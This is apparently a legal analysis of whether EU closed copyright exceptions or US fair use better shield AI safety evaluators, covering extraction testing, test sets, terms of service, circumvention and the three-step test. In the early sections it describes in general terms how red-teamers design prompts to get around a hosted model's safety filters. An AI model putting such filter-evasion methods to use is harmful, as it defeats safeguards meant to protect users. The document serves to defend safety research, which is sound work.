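# Closed Copyright Exceptions or Open-Ended Fair Use: Which Better Protects AI Safety Testing from Legal Liability

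## What safety evaluators do and what they can be sued for

Safety evaluation means testing an AI model or system for harmful, unreliable or unlawful behavior. It includes audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke such behavior. Developers test their own models. Independent evaluators, whom the developer neither employs nor commissions, also test them, sometimes without the developer's consent.

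Copyright law can restrict safety evaluators' work because it gives authors the exclusive right to copy their works and make them available to the public. Every copyright system excuses some copying. In the European Union, legislation lists the purposes for which people may copy without permission, while in the United States, courts can excuse any use they find fair. A developer can also sue an evaluator under a contract, computer-access law or the ban on breaking digital locks, and a copyright exception may not help against those claims.

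### Six acts and the claims they may trigger

Most evaluations combine several of these acts:

| Act | Possible claims | Likely claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a hosted model | Breach of contract; unauthorized access | The provider |
| Downloading, running and inspecting an open-weight model | Reproduction; breach of license | The developer; authors whose text the weights contain |
| Copying protected works into a test set | Reproduction | Authors and publishers |
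| Drawing out stored training text | Reproduction; breach of contract if the model is hosted | Authors and publishers; the provider |
| Getting past a technical lock | Circumvention | The owner of the work behind the lock |
| Publishing results and test sets | Reproduction; communication to the public (in the US, distribution or display) | Authors and publishers |

Users can reach a hosted model only through the provider's website or programming interface. Evaluators test it by sending prompts and recording the answers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which assessed a request to let AI researchers bypass digital locks, describes how this testing works. Researchers read the provider's content policy, try to make the model produce what the policy forbids, study the filters that block them, design prompts that get around those filters, and share what they find.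 One study in the rulemaking record tried its prompts on thirteen forbidden scenarios from OpenAI's usage policy, including malware, fraud and health advice.

None of this testing obviously copies a protected work. Breach of contract is a more likely claim, because opening an account usually means accepting the provider's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that leading companies' terms at the time prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws, and that some researchers had lost their accounts. A provider might also claim unauthorized access under a statute such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, arguing that an evaluator who breaks the terms no longer has permission to use the system.

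Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run the model on their own computers. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that turn an input into an output. Evaluators with the weights can inspect the model's internal workings and repeat a test on an unchanged version, which closed systems rarely allow, according to Longpre and colleagues. However, downloading the weights copies them. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) quotes the 2001 copyright directive, under which the EU reproduction right covers direct and indirect, temporary and permanent, and whole and partial copies. Loading the weights into memory may therefore count as copying too. Whether these copies infringe depends on whether the weights are, or contain, something that copyright protects. The developer's license may also attach conditions to the download.

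A test set is a fixed collection of material on which evaluators measure a model. No outside author has a claim if evaluators write the questions themselves, but if they use news articles, photographs or passages from novels, they reproduce those works. *Copyright Law and the Lifecycle of Machine Learning Models* (Kretschmer, Margoni and Oruç, 2024) points out that copyright covers almost all the texts, images and videos in machine-learning collections, though not data and information. The paper is about training material, but the same holds for a test set.

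Some evaluations try to make a model reproduce text it has memorized from its training data, which is called extraction. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper 2026) describes how a tester gives the model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a book and measures the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, that probability was above 95% throughout the first *Harry Potter* novel and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The researchers could not extract the text of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. To rule out coincidence, they tested books that the model could not have memorized, such as sequels from after its training, and found probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. Even a success rate of one in a thousand is therefore strong evidence of memorization.

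Each successful extraction also makes a new copy of the passage, and the passage's author may object. If the model is hosted, its provider may object too. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over reproduced articles, OpenAI answered that the newspaper had used "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use" (Henderson and Lemley 2024, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*).

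Evaluators sometimes have to get past a technological protection measure (TPM), a technical lock that controls access to a protected work or copying of it. The encryption on an e-book is a TPM, and a password check on a web service can be one too. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute bans circumventing access locks, and EU law has its own ban. A circumvention claim is separate from an infringement claim, so an evaluator might have a good defense for the copying and still face a claim for breaking the lock. It is less clear that a prompt that bypasses a model's safety rules breaks any lock, and in 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for AI research partly for that reason.

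Publication carries the most visible risk. A paper that prints extracted passages reproduces them, and posting them online may also fall under the EU right of communication to the public, which includes making a work available for people to access when and where they choose. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that spreading AI outputs through public interfaces may trigger this right. The argument concerns AI providers, but an evaluator who posts the same text online is in a similar position. The U.S. Copyright Office found that many researchers redacted or shortened harmful outputs, or showed only a few examples, to prevent misuse. This also limits how much protected text they publish.

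### Developers and authors hold different rights

The developer controls the accounts, the terms of service and any trade secrets, and holds copyright in code. Outside authors and publishers have no contract with the evaluator and no control over the model, but they own the copyright in the novels, articles and lyrics that may appear in a test set or an output. A developer can waive only its own rights, so an evaluator with the developer's permission could still face a claim from a novelist.

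Authors and publishers also sue more often than AI developers do. Meta sent takedown notices in 2023 to websites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama weights, then gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use. Lemley and Cooper count more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright, which target the companies that build the systems. A novelist might welcome a test showing that a model has stored her book, since it would help her case against the developer, but she would still have the right to object to the evaluator's copies.

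The two kinds of claim sometimes overlap. Midjourney, an image-generation company, once warned users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed someone else's rights and this cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". At the time, researchers were testing whether image models produced infringing pictures. According to Henderson and Lemley, the company removed the sentence after they complained.

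### Whether the weights are a protected work

*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) notes that copyright can protect the software that trains and runs a model, but treats the status of the weights as an open question.

Henderson and Lemley think US copyright probably does not cover model weights. US law requires a human author, and although developers choose the training data and the method, an automated process sets the individual numbers. The weights are also functional, and the statute excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation. Copyright does protect object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, which, like weights, few people can read. Henderson and Lemley distinguish the two because object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. A developer could instead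 argue that the weights are a compressed version of works it owns, but this would be awkward for a company that is telling authors in other lawsuits that its model does not store their books.

The position in the EU is similar. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide by lawyers at Sidley Austin, calls copyright in weights doubtful because EU law protects an author's free and creative choices, and optimization makes none. It finds no ruling from the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, that establishes such a right. Sousa e Silva (2024), in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, considers whether the separate EU database right might apply instead. That right rewards investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting data, not in creating it, which would seem to count against weights, because training generates them. How a model is classified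 also matters for evaluators. Wolters Kluwer's *The Jungle Bird, El Diablo, and the Zombie* explains that protection depends on whether a model counts as a computer program, a mathematical method or another type of work, and that most open licenses have no effect on material that copyright does not protect.

Developers probably have no copyright in their weights, but no court has decided the question, so an evaluator who relies on that view is taking a risk.

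Model weights may also contain copies of outside authors' works. If they do, everyone who downloads the model copies those works, including an evaluator who never prompts it. Courts disagree on whether weights contain copies. In November 2025 a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that song lyrics memorized in a model's parameters were reproductions. An English court found in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy. US courts had not decided the point when Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026, but the two expect courts to ask how easily a work can be extracted. On that approach, they tentatively conclude that Llama 3.1 70B probably contains *Harry Potter* but probably not *Sandman Slim*, and that a book that emerges only after hundreds or thousands of attempts is probably not stored as a copy in the legal sense. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of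 the lawsuits they discuss.

Evaluators may therefore be unable to find out whether downloading a model copied a novel until they have downloaded the model and run the extraction test. The Court of Justice of the European Union may not settle the matter soon. Its first generative AI case, *Like Company v Google*, included questions about training, but Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the Court, treats them as hypothetical. According to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court's press release on his opinion, he recommends that the Court declare them inadmissible.

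### When an evaluation needs no exception

An exception matters only if the evaluator has done something that copyright restricts. Suppose an evaluator writes 500 questions about dangerous chemicals, sends them to a hosted model and counts the refusals. The questions are the evaluator's own. The weights and code stay on the provider's servers, and the U.S. Copyright Office doubted that users of such systems access the model itself, because their prompts may pass through other programs first. The answers are unlikely to belong to the provider either. The Office does not regard text generated without human creative input as protectable, and several providers assign whatever rights they have in the output to the user. Studying how a program behaves is also different from copying it, and WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems* explains that even a competitor who does this and then writes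 similar code will generally not infringe.

This covers much, perhaps most, ordinary red-teaming. It stops applying once an answer contains a recognizable passage from someone's book, and it doesn't address the terms of service.

### Closed list and fair use

Under the EU's closed list, copying without permission is lawful only for purposes named in legislation. Safety evaluation is not one of them, so an evaluator has to rely on an exception written for another purpose. One candidate is text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text or data to generate information. The EU adopted two TDM exceptions in 2019. The first covers research organizations and cultural heritage institutions, and the second covers anyone, but the second does not apply if the right holder has expressly reserved its rights. A use that fits an exception must also satisfy the three-step test, a treaty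 rule that confines exceptions to certain special cases that do not conflict with normal exploitation of the work and do not unreasonably prejudice the right holder.

Fair use, in section 107 of the US copyright statute, is not limited to a fixed list of purposes. A court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market. An evaluator therefore does not have to fit a listed purpose, but usually gets a definite answer only after someone has sued. The U.S. Copyright Office thought that all four factors would favor the researchers whose work it reviewed, if they needed the defense at all. Its view helps evaluators, but it concerned research on hosted models and does not bind a court considering copied novels.

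### What reliable cover means

An evaluator needs to know where it stands before starting work. Four questions measure how far a rule provides that:

- Which acts and which persons does the rule cover? An exception for research organizations may be generous and still leave out a small group of volunteers. A rule that permits copying may not permit publication.
- Can the evaluator know the answer in advance? A precise statute can settle the matter on the day the project begins, although a precise statute that nobody has yet applied to AI models may not.
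- Can a contract or a technical lock take the cover away? Some exceptions come with a contract override, which makes a contract term void where it forbids what the exception allows. Others give way to the terms of service.
- What does a mistake cost? US remedies for infringement include damages and injunctions, and Lemley and Cooper note that courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, which might include the model. For a small organization, the legal fees alone could end the project even if it wins.

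### An invented example

A hypothetical non-profit has three staff, no tie to a university and no commission from any developer. It could be based in Berlin, under German and EU law, or in Boston, under US law. Its project has three steps.

In step (a), the evaluator opens an account with the provider of a hosted model and sends the model prompts designed to make it give dangerous instructions. The provider's terms forbid this kind of testing.

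In step (b), the evaluator downloads an open-weight model and tests whether it has stored passages from 200 copyrighted novels. The evaluator needs the digital text of every novel to prompt the model and check its answers. Some of the novels are available only as encrypted e-books.

In step (c), it publishes a report with excerpts from the model's output, along with the test set, so that others can repeat the work. The test set contains passages from all 200 novels.

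The provider is the likely claimant in step (a), and the novelists and their publishers are the likely claimants in steps (b) and (c). The open-weight model's developer might also sue over step (b) if it can show a right in the weights or a breach of its license. The non-profit has not asked any of them for permission.

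## How the EU's closed list of copyright exceptions works

Suppose a publisher sues the Berlin non-profit for copying its novels. EU law excuses the copying only if the non-profit gets through four steps:

1. It finds a purpose on the EU's list that fits what it did.
2. It confirms that Germany has enacted that exception, and in what form.
3. It meets every condition of the exception.
4. Its use also passes the three-step test.

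The defense fails if any one step fails. Rosati (2025), in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*, notes that once a claimant has shown an apparent infringement, the defendant generally has to prove that an exception applies. An evaluator therefore needs records of what it copied and why.

### What is on the list

Most of the list is in Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001). A directive sets rules that each member state must write into its own law. According to recital 32 in the preamble, the list is exhaustive.

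Article 5 contains twenty-one exceptions. The one for temporary copies is mandatory, and member states may choose whether to enact the other twenty. Five of these excuse only copying, for example by libraries or on photocopiers. The other fifteen can also excuse communicating a work to the public, which an evaluator would do by publishing a test set. Their purposes include parody, religious celebrations and the reconstruction of buildings.

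None of the twenty-one mentions testing, auditing or safety research. These come closest:

| Exception | What it covers | Main obstacle for an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1) | Temporary copies within a technological process | Test sets and downloaded weights stay on disk |
| Article 5(2)(b) | Private copying by a natural person | An organization's project is not private use |
| Article 5(3)(a) | Illustration for teaching or scientific research | Non-commercial purposes only; national limits vary |
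| Article 5(3)(d) | Quotation for purposes such as criticism or review | Covers extracts in a report more easily than a whole test set |
| Article 5(3)(e) | Public security | National law may reserve it for public authorities |
| Article 5(3)(l) | Demonstration or repair of equipment | Testing a model is neither |

The public security exception might cover someone who tests whether a model explains how to make a weapon, since the directive's wording does not confine it to the police, but the evaluator has to rely on the national version. Section 45 of the German copyright act lets courts and authorities copy portraits for public security, and lets people make single copies for official proceedings. Neither rule helps a private group that wants to copy novels. The last exception on the list lets states keep minor exceptions from their older law, but only for analogue uses.

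Member states cannot add to the list, but the EU legislature can. Directive 2019/790 created new mandatory exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), digital teaching and the preservation of cultural heritage. In a reply to Parliament, the European Commission (2026) described the two TDM exceptions as a way to increase legal certainty and support research and innovation.

The Commission's 2016 proposal would have allowed TDM only for research organizations. According to Rosati, the second exception, which is open to everyone, came from the Council of member states' governments. The Council proposed letting member states choose whether to adopt it, but the final text made it mandatory. Without this exception, the 2019 directive would not have covered TDM by an independent evaluator outside a research organization.

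### Three judgments on fundamental rights

Copyright can conflict with freedoms in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as freedom of expression. On 29 July 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided three German cases on whether those freedoms can excuse a use that no listed exception covers.

The CJEU's *Funke Medien v Germany* (2019) concerned weekly reports on German military deployments abroad. A newspaper publisher asked for eleven years of these reports, and the authorities refused, citing security. The publisher obtained many of them anyway and put scanned pages online as the "Afghanistan Papers". The government sued for copyright infringement and won an injunction in the lower courts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the CJEU whether freedom of information and freedom of the press could justify the publication even if no listed exception covered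 it.

The CJEU's *Spiegel Online v Volker Beck* (2019) concerned a news site that had published a politician's old manuscript alongside the version printed in a 1988 book so that readers could compare them. The politician had long maintained that the book's publisher distorted his meaning. The German court asked the CJEU, among other things, whether the site should have requested permission first. According to IPPT's *Author's consent not required when using work* (2019), the CJEU answered that a state may not restrict the news-reporting exception to cases where a prior request was not reasonably possible.

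The third case, *Pelham*, concerned a sample from Kraftwerk's 1977 song *Metall auf Metall*, which two German producers used in a song released twenty years later, according to the CJEU's *Sampling without authorisation can infringe a phonogram producer's rights* (2019). The producers relied on section 24 of the German copyright act, which permitted the "free use" of a work to create a new and independent one. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Sample, sample in my song, can they tell where you are from?* points out that Article 5 contains no such open-worded exception. Advocate General Szpunar had left room for such a rule if it did not extend the listed exceptions, but the Court did not follow him. Germany repealed section 24 in 2021.

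In all three cases, the Court refused to allow exceptions outside the list on the basis of fundamental rights. In *Funke Medien*, it reasoned first that the legislature had expressly intended the list to be exhaustive. It added that the directive already balances authors' property against users' freedoms by granting exclusive rights and providing exceptions to them. If each state could add exceptions, the law would again differ across the EU and legal certainty would suffer.

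An evaluator's defence based on scientific freedom would probably fail too. The Charter protects scientific freedom in the same article as artistic freedom, which the producers in *Pelham* invoked unsuccessfully. The Court's reasoning about the exhaustive list does not depend on which freedom the user invokes.

### Strict interpretation and effectiveness

Fundamental rights still affect how courts read the exceptions on the list. Courts start from the principle that exceptions should be interpreted strictly, because they depart from the general rule that authors control copying. Applied alone, this principle would settle most doubts against the evaluator.

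The CJEU counterbalanced this principle in *Funke Medien*, holding that exceptions give users rights of their own, so courts must interpret them in a way that keeps them effective and respects their purpose. This matters most for exceptions that protect fundamental freedoms, such as those for news reporting and quotation. The Court also observed that intellectual property is not an absolute right. National courts must therefore choose a reading that fits the exception's wording and fully respects the Charter.

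In the military reports case, the German court doubted that the publisher had "reported" anything, because it had posted the documents without summarizing them. A stricter reading of "reporting" would have ended the publisher's defense there, but the CJEU held that the posting might count because the website presented the documents in a structured form, with an introductory note, links and space for comments.

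The same two principles limit national legislatures. A state that enacts an optional exception must include all of the directive's conditions and keep the exception effective.

Under these judgments, an evaluator cannot rely on the argument that safety testing deserves an exception because it is valuable, but can still argue that a court should read "scientific research" generously because the Charter protects science. The second argument is plausible, although in these passages the Court was discussing reporting and quotation, not research.

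### Temporary copies

Every member state must provide the exception in Article 5(1). To qualify, a copy has to meet five conditions:

- It is temporary.
- It is transient or incidental.
- It is an integral and essential part of a technological process.
- Its sole purpose is to enable either a network transmission by an intermediary or a lawful use of the work.
- It has no independent economic significance.

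Under recital 33 of the directive, a use is lawful if the right holder has authorized it or the law does not restrict it. The recital gives browsing and caching as examples. In *Infopaq*, a 2009 case about a company that scanned newspapers to find search terms for its clients, the Court of Justice held that a copy is transient only if the process deletes it without human intervention once it is no longer necessary.

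In step (a) of the Berlin non-profit's project, the evaluator's browser briefly stores the hosted model's answers. If an answer contains a passage from a novel, this exception probably covers the browser's copy. It would not cover a permanent log of the answers.

Step (b) is harder. The copies of the weights in working memory disappear when the program stops, so they might qualify. The downloaded file stays on disk and the evaluator keeps the 200 novels for the duration of the project, so those copies do not qualify. An evaluator would be in a better position if its program fetched one passage at a time, compared it with the model's output and deleted it at once. But no EU court has ruled on such a design, and the evaluator would still need a lawful source for the passages.

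Rosati reports general agreement that Article 5(1) hardly fits AI training, partly because the copies have independent economic significance. A non-profit that compares passages and sells nothing has a stronger argument that its copies lack such significance, so its main problem is how long it keeps them. In *Like Company v Google*, Szpunar considers that the circumstances also determine whether technical copies are freely permitted when a chatbot retrieves a news article to answer a question.

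### Non-commercial scientific research

Article 5(3)(a) of the directive allows states to permit use "for the sole purpose of illustration for teaching or scientific research". The user must name the source and author unless this is impossible, and may use the work only to the extent that the non-commercial purpose justifies. Since the exception can cover copying and communication to the public, a broad national version could in principle protect steps (b) and (c) of the project.

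The wording is ambiguous, however. If "illustration" applies to research as well as to teaching, the exception covers an extract that helps explain a finding, but perhaps not a whole novel used as raw material. If it applies only to teaching, the exception also covers copying for the research itself.

It is also unclear what counts as scientific research. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?* (2026) finds little formal definition of the term in EU legislation, although the concept has been part of EU copyright law since 1992. A systematic extraction study with a published method looks like research, but it is easier to dispute whether a quick attempt to jailbreak a chatbot, written up as a blog post, qualifies.

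The non-commercial condition is clearer. Under recital 42, it depends on the activity itself, and the organization's structure and funding are not decisive. The Berlin non-profit can therefore accept grants without losing the exception. A company might also qualify for a study it conducts without a commercial aim, and a charity might not qualify when it sells audits to developers.

#### Germany and Ireland

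Member states have turned this one sentence into very different laws. Germany uses percentages. Section 60c of its copyright act contains these limits for non-commercial scientific research:

- A researcher may copy up to 75 percent of a work for their own research.
- A researcher may copy and share up to 15 percent with a specifically limited circle of people for those people's own research, or with individual third parties who check the quality of the research.
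- Small works, illustrations and single articles from specialist or scientific journals are exempt from the percentages.

Under section 60g, a right holder cannot rely on a contract term that restricts these uses.

The section does not require a university post, which helps the Berlin non-profit. But a novel is not a small work, so under this exception the evaluator could copy and test at most three-quarters of each book. If the three colleagues share one collection, the limit may fall to 15 percent, because the copies would then circulate among a group of people. The evaluator could also send the test set to a few outside reviewers within the 15 percent limit. The exception does not cover posting any portion online for everyone, so step (c) would need another legal basis.

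Ireland uses a general standard. Section 50 of its Copyright and Related Rights Act 2000 permits "fair dealing" with a work for research or private study, provided the purpose and extent of the dealing do not unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. A Dublin evaluator could argue that keeping 200 complete novels on a secure computer, where nobody reads them for pleasure, does not reduce the novelists' sales. It might win, and could then test every page. But unlike its counterpart in Berlin, it has no numerical limit to check before it starts.

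The Irish rule resembles fair use but applies only to specified purposes. A closed list therefore does not always produce precise rules. It fixes the purposes for which a state may create exceptions, and the state decides how much to leave to its courts.

### The case for a closed list

Defenders of the closed list can first argue that it is legitimate. Excusing a use takes something from authors, and under the list elected governments and parliaments decide when to do so. The Court of Justice relied on the legislature's intention when it refused to add exceptions itself.

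Another advantage is that users can check the limits before they copy. The Berlin evaluator can read section 60c, count pages and know that copying half of a novel is within the limit. It is then unsure only whether its work counts as scientific research and whether the use passes the three-step test.

Member states also cannot abolish the mandatory TDM exceptions, and Directive 2019/790 makes contract terms unenforceable if they conflict with the one for research organizations. The optional exceptions in the 2001 directive, including the only one that explicitly covers scientific research in general, have neither protection.

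### The case against it

Critics doubt that the list delivers the certainty it was meant to provide. The Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz called the 2001 directive "a badly drafted, compromise-ridden, ambiguous piece of legislation", and *Copyright in the EU* repeats this verdict in its critique of Article 5. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, says that optional and ambiguous provisions, together with aggressive contracts and technical barriers, leave libraries, universities and similar institutions to choose between risking infringement and abandoning worthwhile projects. A three-person non-profit with no legal department faces the same choice.

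The list is also slow to change. The EU adopted it in 2001 and didn't add exceptions for text and data mining until 2019. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Europe's next copyright reform moves a step closer to reality* argues that EU law depends on legislators' readiness to review the exceptions because it has no principle-based rule such as fair use. AI models can change considerably in a few months, and evaluators may need new kinds of copying just as quickly.

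The optional research exception also differs between member states. The European University Association's *EUA response to the call for evidence* says these differences create legal uncertainty for cross-border projects. If the Berlin non-profit worked with a Dublin partner, one might be able to hold complete novels that the other could not lawfully copy.

In *Fair Use in Europe* (2011), Hugenholtz and fellow copyright scholar Martin Senftleben partly defended the system. They argued that many entries in Article 5 are broad categories that leave member states considerable room, so a state could adopt more flexible exceptions without any change to EU law. The Irish statute supports their point. However, *Pelham* later made clear that this flexibility has to stay within the listed purposes, and evaluators still depend on each state's willingness to use it.

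Senftleben, Szkalej and colleagues, in *Towards a European Research Freedom Act*, propose a research exemption that would be mandatory for every member state and open-ended enough to cover new research methods. They also propose clearer rules on lawful access and more flexibility for public-private partnerships. *An EU Copyright Framework for Research*, by Sganga, Geiger and colleagues, also calls for a general mandatory exception. Both proposals would keep the closed list and widen one entry on it, so an evaluator would still have to show that its testing is research.

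### The Commission's 2026 consultation

The European Commission is considering a reform of this kind. On 13 May 2026, it opened a call for evidence for a possible "Directive enhancing the copyright environment for European creativity and innovation", according to OPI's *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform*. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?* lists four areas in the call, including easier use of protected content in research, which might involve clarifying or further harmonizing the exception in the 2001 directive.

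A more detailed consultation followed on 29 September. The Commission's announcement, *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis*, lists the subjects as AI, online piracy, payments to performers and music producers, and scientific research. The Commission set a deadline of 3 November and later moved it to 10 November. The questionnaire, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has separate pages for generative AI and for research. Safety evaluation falls under both, but no page heading mentions it.

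In *Silence Has a Cost*, Stephen Wyber (2026), writing for Knowledge Rights 21, a group that campaigns for wider access to knowledge, urges researchers to respond. He says respondents can describe the problems caused by inconsistent national laws, the restriction to non-commercial research, and publishers' use of contracts and digital locks. He also warns that new payment duties and audits aimed at large AI companies could affect smaller and public models.

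Creative Commons, which publishes standard licenses for sharing works, supports reform. Its *Key Issues* (2026) proposes a broad, mandatory EU-wide exception with no commercial restriction, which contracts and technical locks could not override. It also proposes that the EU let researchers make their TDM datasets public so that others can reproduce the results. If a court accepted the Berlin non-profit's work as TDM under the research exception, the dataset change could allow it to publish the test set in step (c).

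In December 2025, a group of publishers' organizations issued *Critique of ongoing "Economic analysis of options"* (2025), which disputed the need for legislation and accused a Commission-funded study of confirmation bias. An outside consortium completed the study in April 2026. According to the IP Helpdesk (2026), the consortium used surveys, interviews and publication data to assess a harmonized research exception and a right for researchers to republish their work. In *Ten Findings Policymakers Should Read Before Proposing Research Rights Reform*, Wyber (2026) reports the study's main finding that more ambitious reform would bring greater benefits for research and more disruption for established publishers. The study concerns scholarly publishing, so it provides little evidence about the effects on novelists whose books appear in a test set.

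The timing is uncertain. OPI reports that the Commission expects to present any proposal during 2027, while Wyber thought in October 2026 that legislation might be only a few months away. Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on a text, and member states would have to enact it. Directive 2019/790 took almost five years to get from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws. At that pace, a 2027 proposal would reach national law in late 2031 or 2032.

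## The three-step test and whether open-ended clauses pass it

A legislature that wants to excuse copying for AI safety evaluation has to comply with the three-step test in the copyright treaties, which almost every country has joined. Under Article 13 of TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), an exception must be confined to "certain special cases", must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the right holder's legitimate interests.

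Critics of fair use say it fails the three-step test's requirement that exceptions be limited to "certain special cases", because it covers any purpose a court accepts. If they are right, other countries cannot safely copy the American design, but otherwise the EU could adopt an open-ended exception without breaking its treaty obligations.

### Origins of the test

The drafters of the copyright treaties accepted from the start that authors' rights have limits. In a study for WIPO, the scholar Sam Ricketson quotes the Swiss delegate Numa Droz, who said in 1884 that "limits to absolute protection are rightly set by the public interest".

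The test dates from 1967, when a conference in Stockholm revised the main copyright treaty, the Berne Convention, and gave authors a general right to control reproduction. Member countries already had many exceptions. A study group that prepared the conference thought it futile to expect countries to give them up, but wanted to reserve for authors every form of exploitation that had, or was likely to acquire, "considerable economic or practical importance". The test, set out in Article 9(2) of the convention, was the compromise between these two aims.

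The conference report used photocopying to explain the three-step test. Making a very large number of copies conflicts with normal exploitation, so the law may not permit it. Making a rather large number for use in industry may be acceptable if the law requires the user to pay. Making a small number may be allowed without payment, particularly for individual or scientific use. An evaluator who keeps one working copy of each of 200 novels is closest to the last example.

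### Whom each version binds

The three-step test in Article 9(2) of the Berne Convention is directed at states and covers only the reproduction right. In 1994, TRIPS extended the test to the other exclusive rights, such as communication to the public. It also made the test enforceable by letting one WTO member bring a case against another.

Neither the Berne Convention nor TRIPS lets a novelist sue an evaluator for failing the three-step test. American courts apply the US copyright statute, and Congress declared in 1988 that the Berne Convention has no direct effect in those courts. If fair use breached TRIPS, another government would have to complain, and an evaluator in the US could still rely on section 107 until Congress changed it.

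An evaluator in Berlin is in a weaker position. Article 5(5) of Directive 2001/29 repeats the test and provides that the exceptions "shall only be applied" in cases that satisfy it. The test therefore limits national legislatures, and courts also use it to decide individual disputes. In 2006, France's highest court relied on the test's normal-exploitation step to reject a DVD buyer's claim that he was entitled to make a private copy. The 2019 directive applies the same test to its two TDM exceptions.

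Copying novels to test an AI model is a new use of works, and Recital 44 of the 2001 directive adds that some exceptions may have to be "even more limited" for such uses.

### How a WTO panel read the three steps

The most detailed interpretation of the three-step test is in a WTO dispute panel's report, *United States* (2000), on section 110(5) of the US copyright statute. The European Communities challenged the section's two exemptions, which let businesses play broadcast music to customers without paying.

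The "business exemption", which Congress added in 1998, covered bars and restaurants smaller than 3,750 square feet and shops smaller than 2,000. Larger premises also qualified if they met limits on loudspeakers and screens. The older "homestyle exemption" covered anyone who used a single receiver of a kind common in private homes. Congress had based it on a 1975 Supreme Court case about a 1,055-square-foot fast-food restaurant with a radio and four speakers. After 1998, the only music the homestyle exemption still covered was broadcasts of operas, musicals and similar dramatic works.

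#### Certain special cases

The panel took "certain" to mean that the law must define the exception clearly. A legislature need not identify every situation in advance, provided the exception's scope is "known and particularised". The panel took "special" to mean that the exception must also be narrow. It measured narrowness partly by counting potential users, and declined to judge whether an exception's purpose was good.

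The business exemption failed because it was too wide, although nobody disputed that it was clear. According to a study the European side submitted, about 70 percent of restaurants, 73 percent of bars and 45 percent of shops could use it. The homestyle exemption passed because only 16 percent of restaurants, 13.5 percent of bars and 18 percent of shops were as small as the restaurant in the Supreme Court case.

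The homestyle exemption, however, was much less precise. The European side called its wording vague and "a moving target" because home equipment changes. American courts had weighed factors such as floor area, the number of speakers, their distance from the receiver, and noise. The panel still accepted the exemption because courts since 1976 had applied it narrowly and consistently in the vast majority of cases.

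#### Normal exploitation

Normal exploitation covers the ways right holders ordinarily earn money from a work. The panel also included ways that could plausibly become considerably important. An exempted use conflicts with normal exploitation if it competes economically with these ways of earning money and deprives right holders of "significant or tangible commercial gains". A use does not conflict merely because someone profits from it, since hardly any exception would survive such a rule.

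The United States pointed out that the collecting societies, which license music for composers, had licensed few of these restaurants. The panel did not find this decisive, because right holders may fail to license a use when the law already exempts it or when enforcement costs too much. It also expected businesses to switch from CDs, which required a license, to free radio. The business exemption therefore failed this step too. The homestyle exemption passed because the panel had no evidence that anyone licensed bars or shops to play broadcasts of whole operas.

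#### Unreasonable prejudice

Every exception harms right holders to some degree, so the panel accepted that some prejudice must be reasonable. It held that prejudice becomes unreasonable when an exception causes, or could cause, an "unreasonable loss of income".

The United States estimated European right holders' annual losses from the two largest collecting societies at between about $416,000 and $708,000. The European estimate was $53.65 million for right holders of all nationalities. The panel adopted neither estimate. It held that the United States had the burden of proof and had not shown that the losses from the business exemption were reasonable. It found no significant losses from the homestyle exemption.

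An exception has to pass all three steps. Dinwoodie, writing soon after the decision, described it as the first and only panel report on a TRIPS copyright provision, and considered how such rulings might reduce countries' freedom to design their own laws. In practice, the US, which lost the case, has had a long time to comply. In the WTO's *United States* (2021), a status report from July of that year, the US government was still reporting on its implementation twenty-one years after the ruling.

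### The Court of Justice uses the test to narrow exceptions

In the CJEU case *ACI v Thuiskopie* (2014), usually called *ACI Adam*, importers and manufacturers of blank discs challenged a Dutch levy that compensated authors for private copying, which Dutch law allowed. The amount reflected copies that people made from illegal downloads, and the companies objected to paying for those. The Dutch Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether the private copying exception covered copies from unlawful sources, and whether the three-step test could expand an exception or only narrow it.

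The Court answered that the test cannot extend the listed exceptions, then relied on it to exclude copies from unlawful sources. It reasoned that allowing such copies would encourage piracy and reduce sales, which conflicts with normal exploitation, and would unreasonably prejudice authors by forcing them to tolerate infringement. Wolters Kluwer's *No more downloading from unlawful sources?* explains that states may therefore exempt private copying only when the source is lawful.

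Quintais, a copyright scholar, criticizes the judgment for treating the test as a restriction when it could also enable exceptions. He argues that a flexible reading would better serve the directive's aim of balancing interests. He also argues that the Court did not justify its view of normal exploitation or consider users' privacy.

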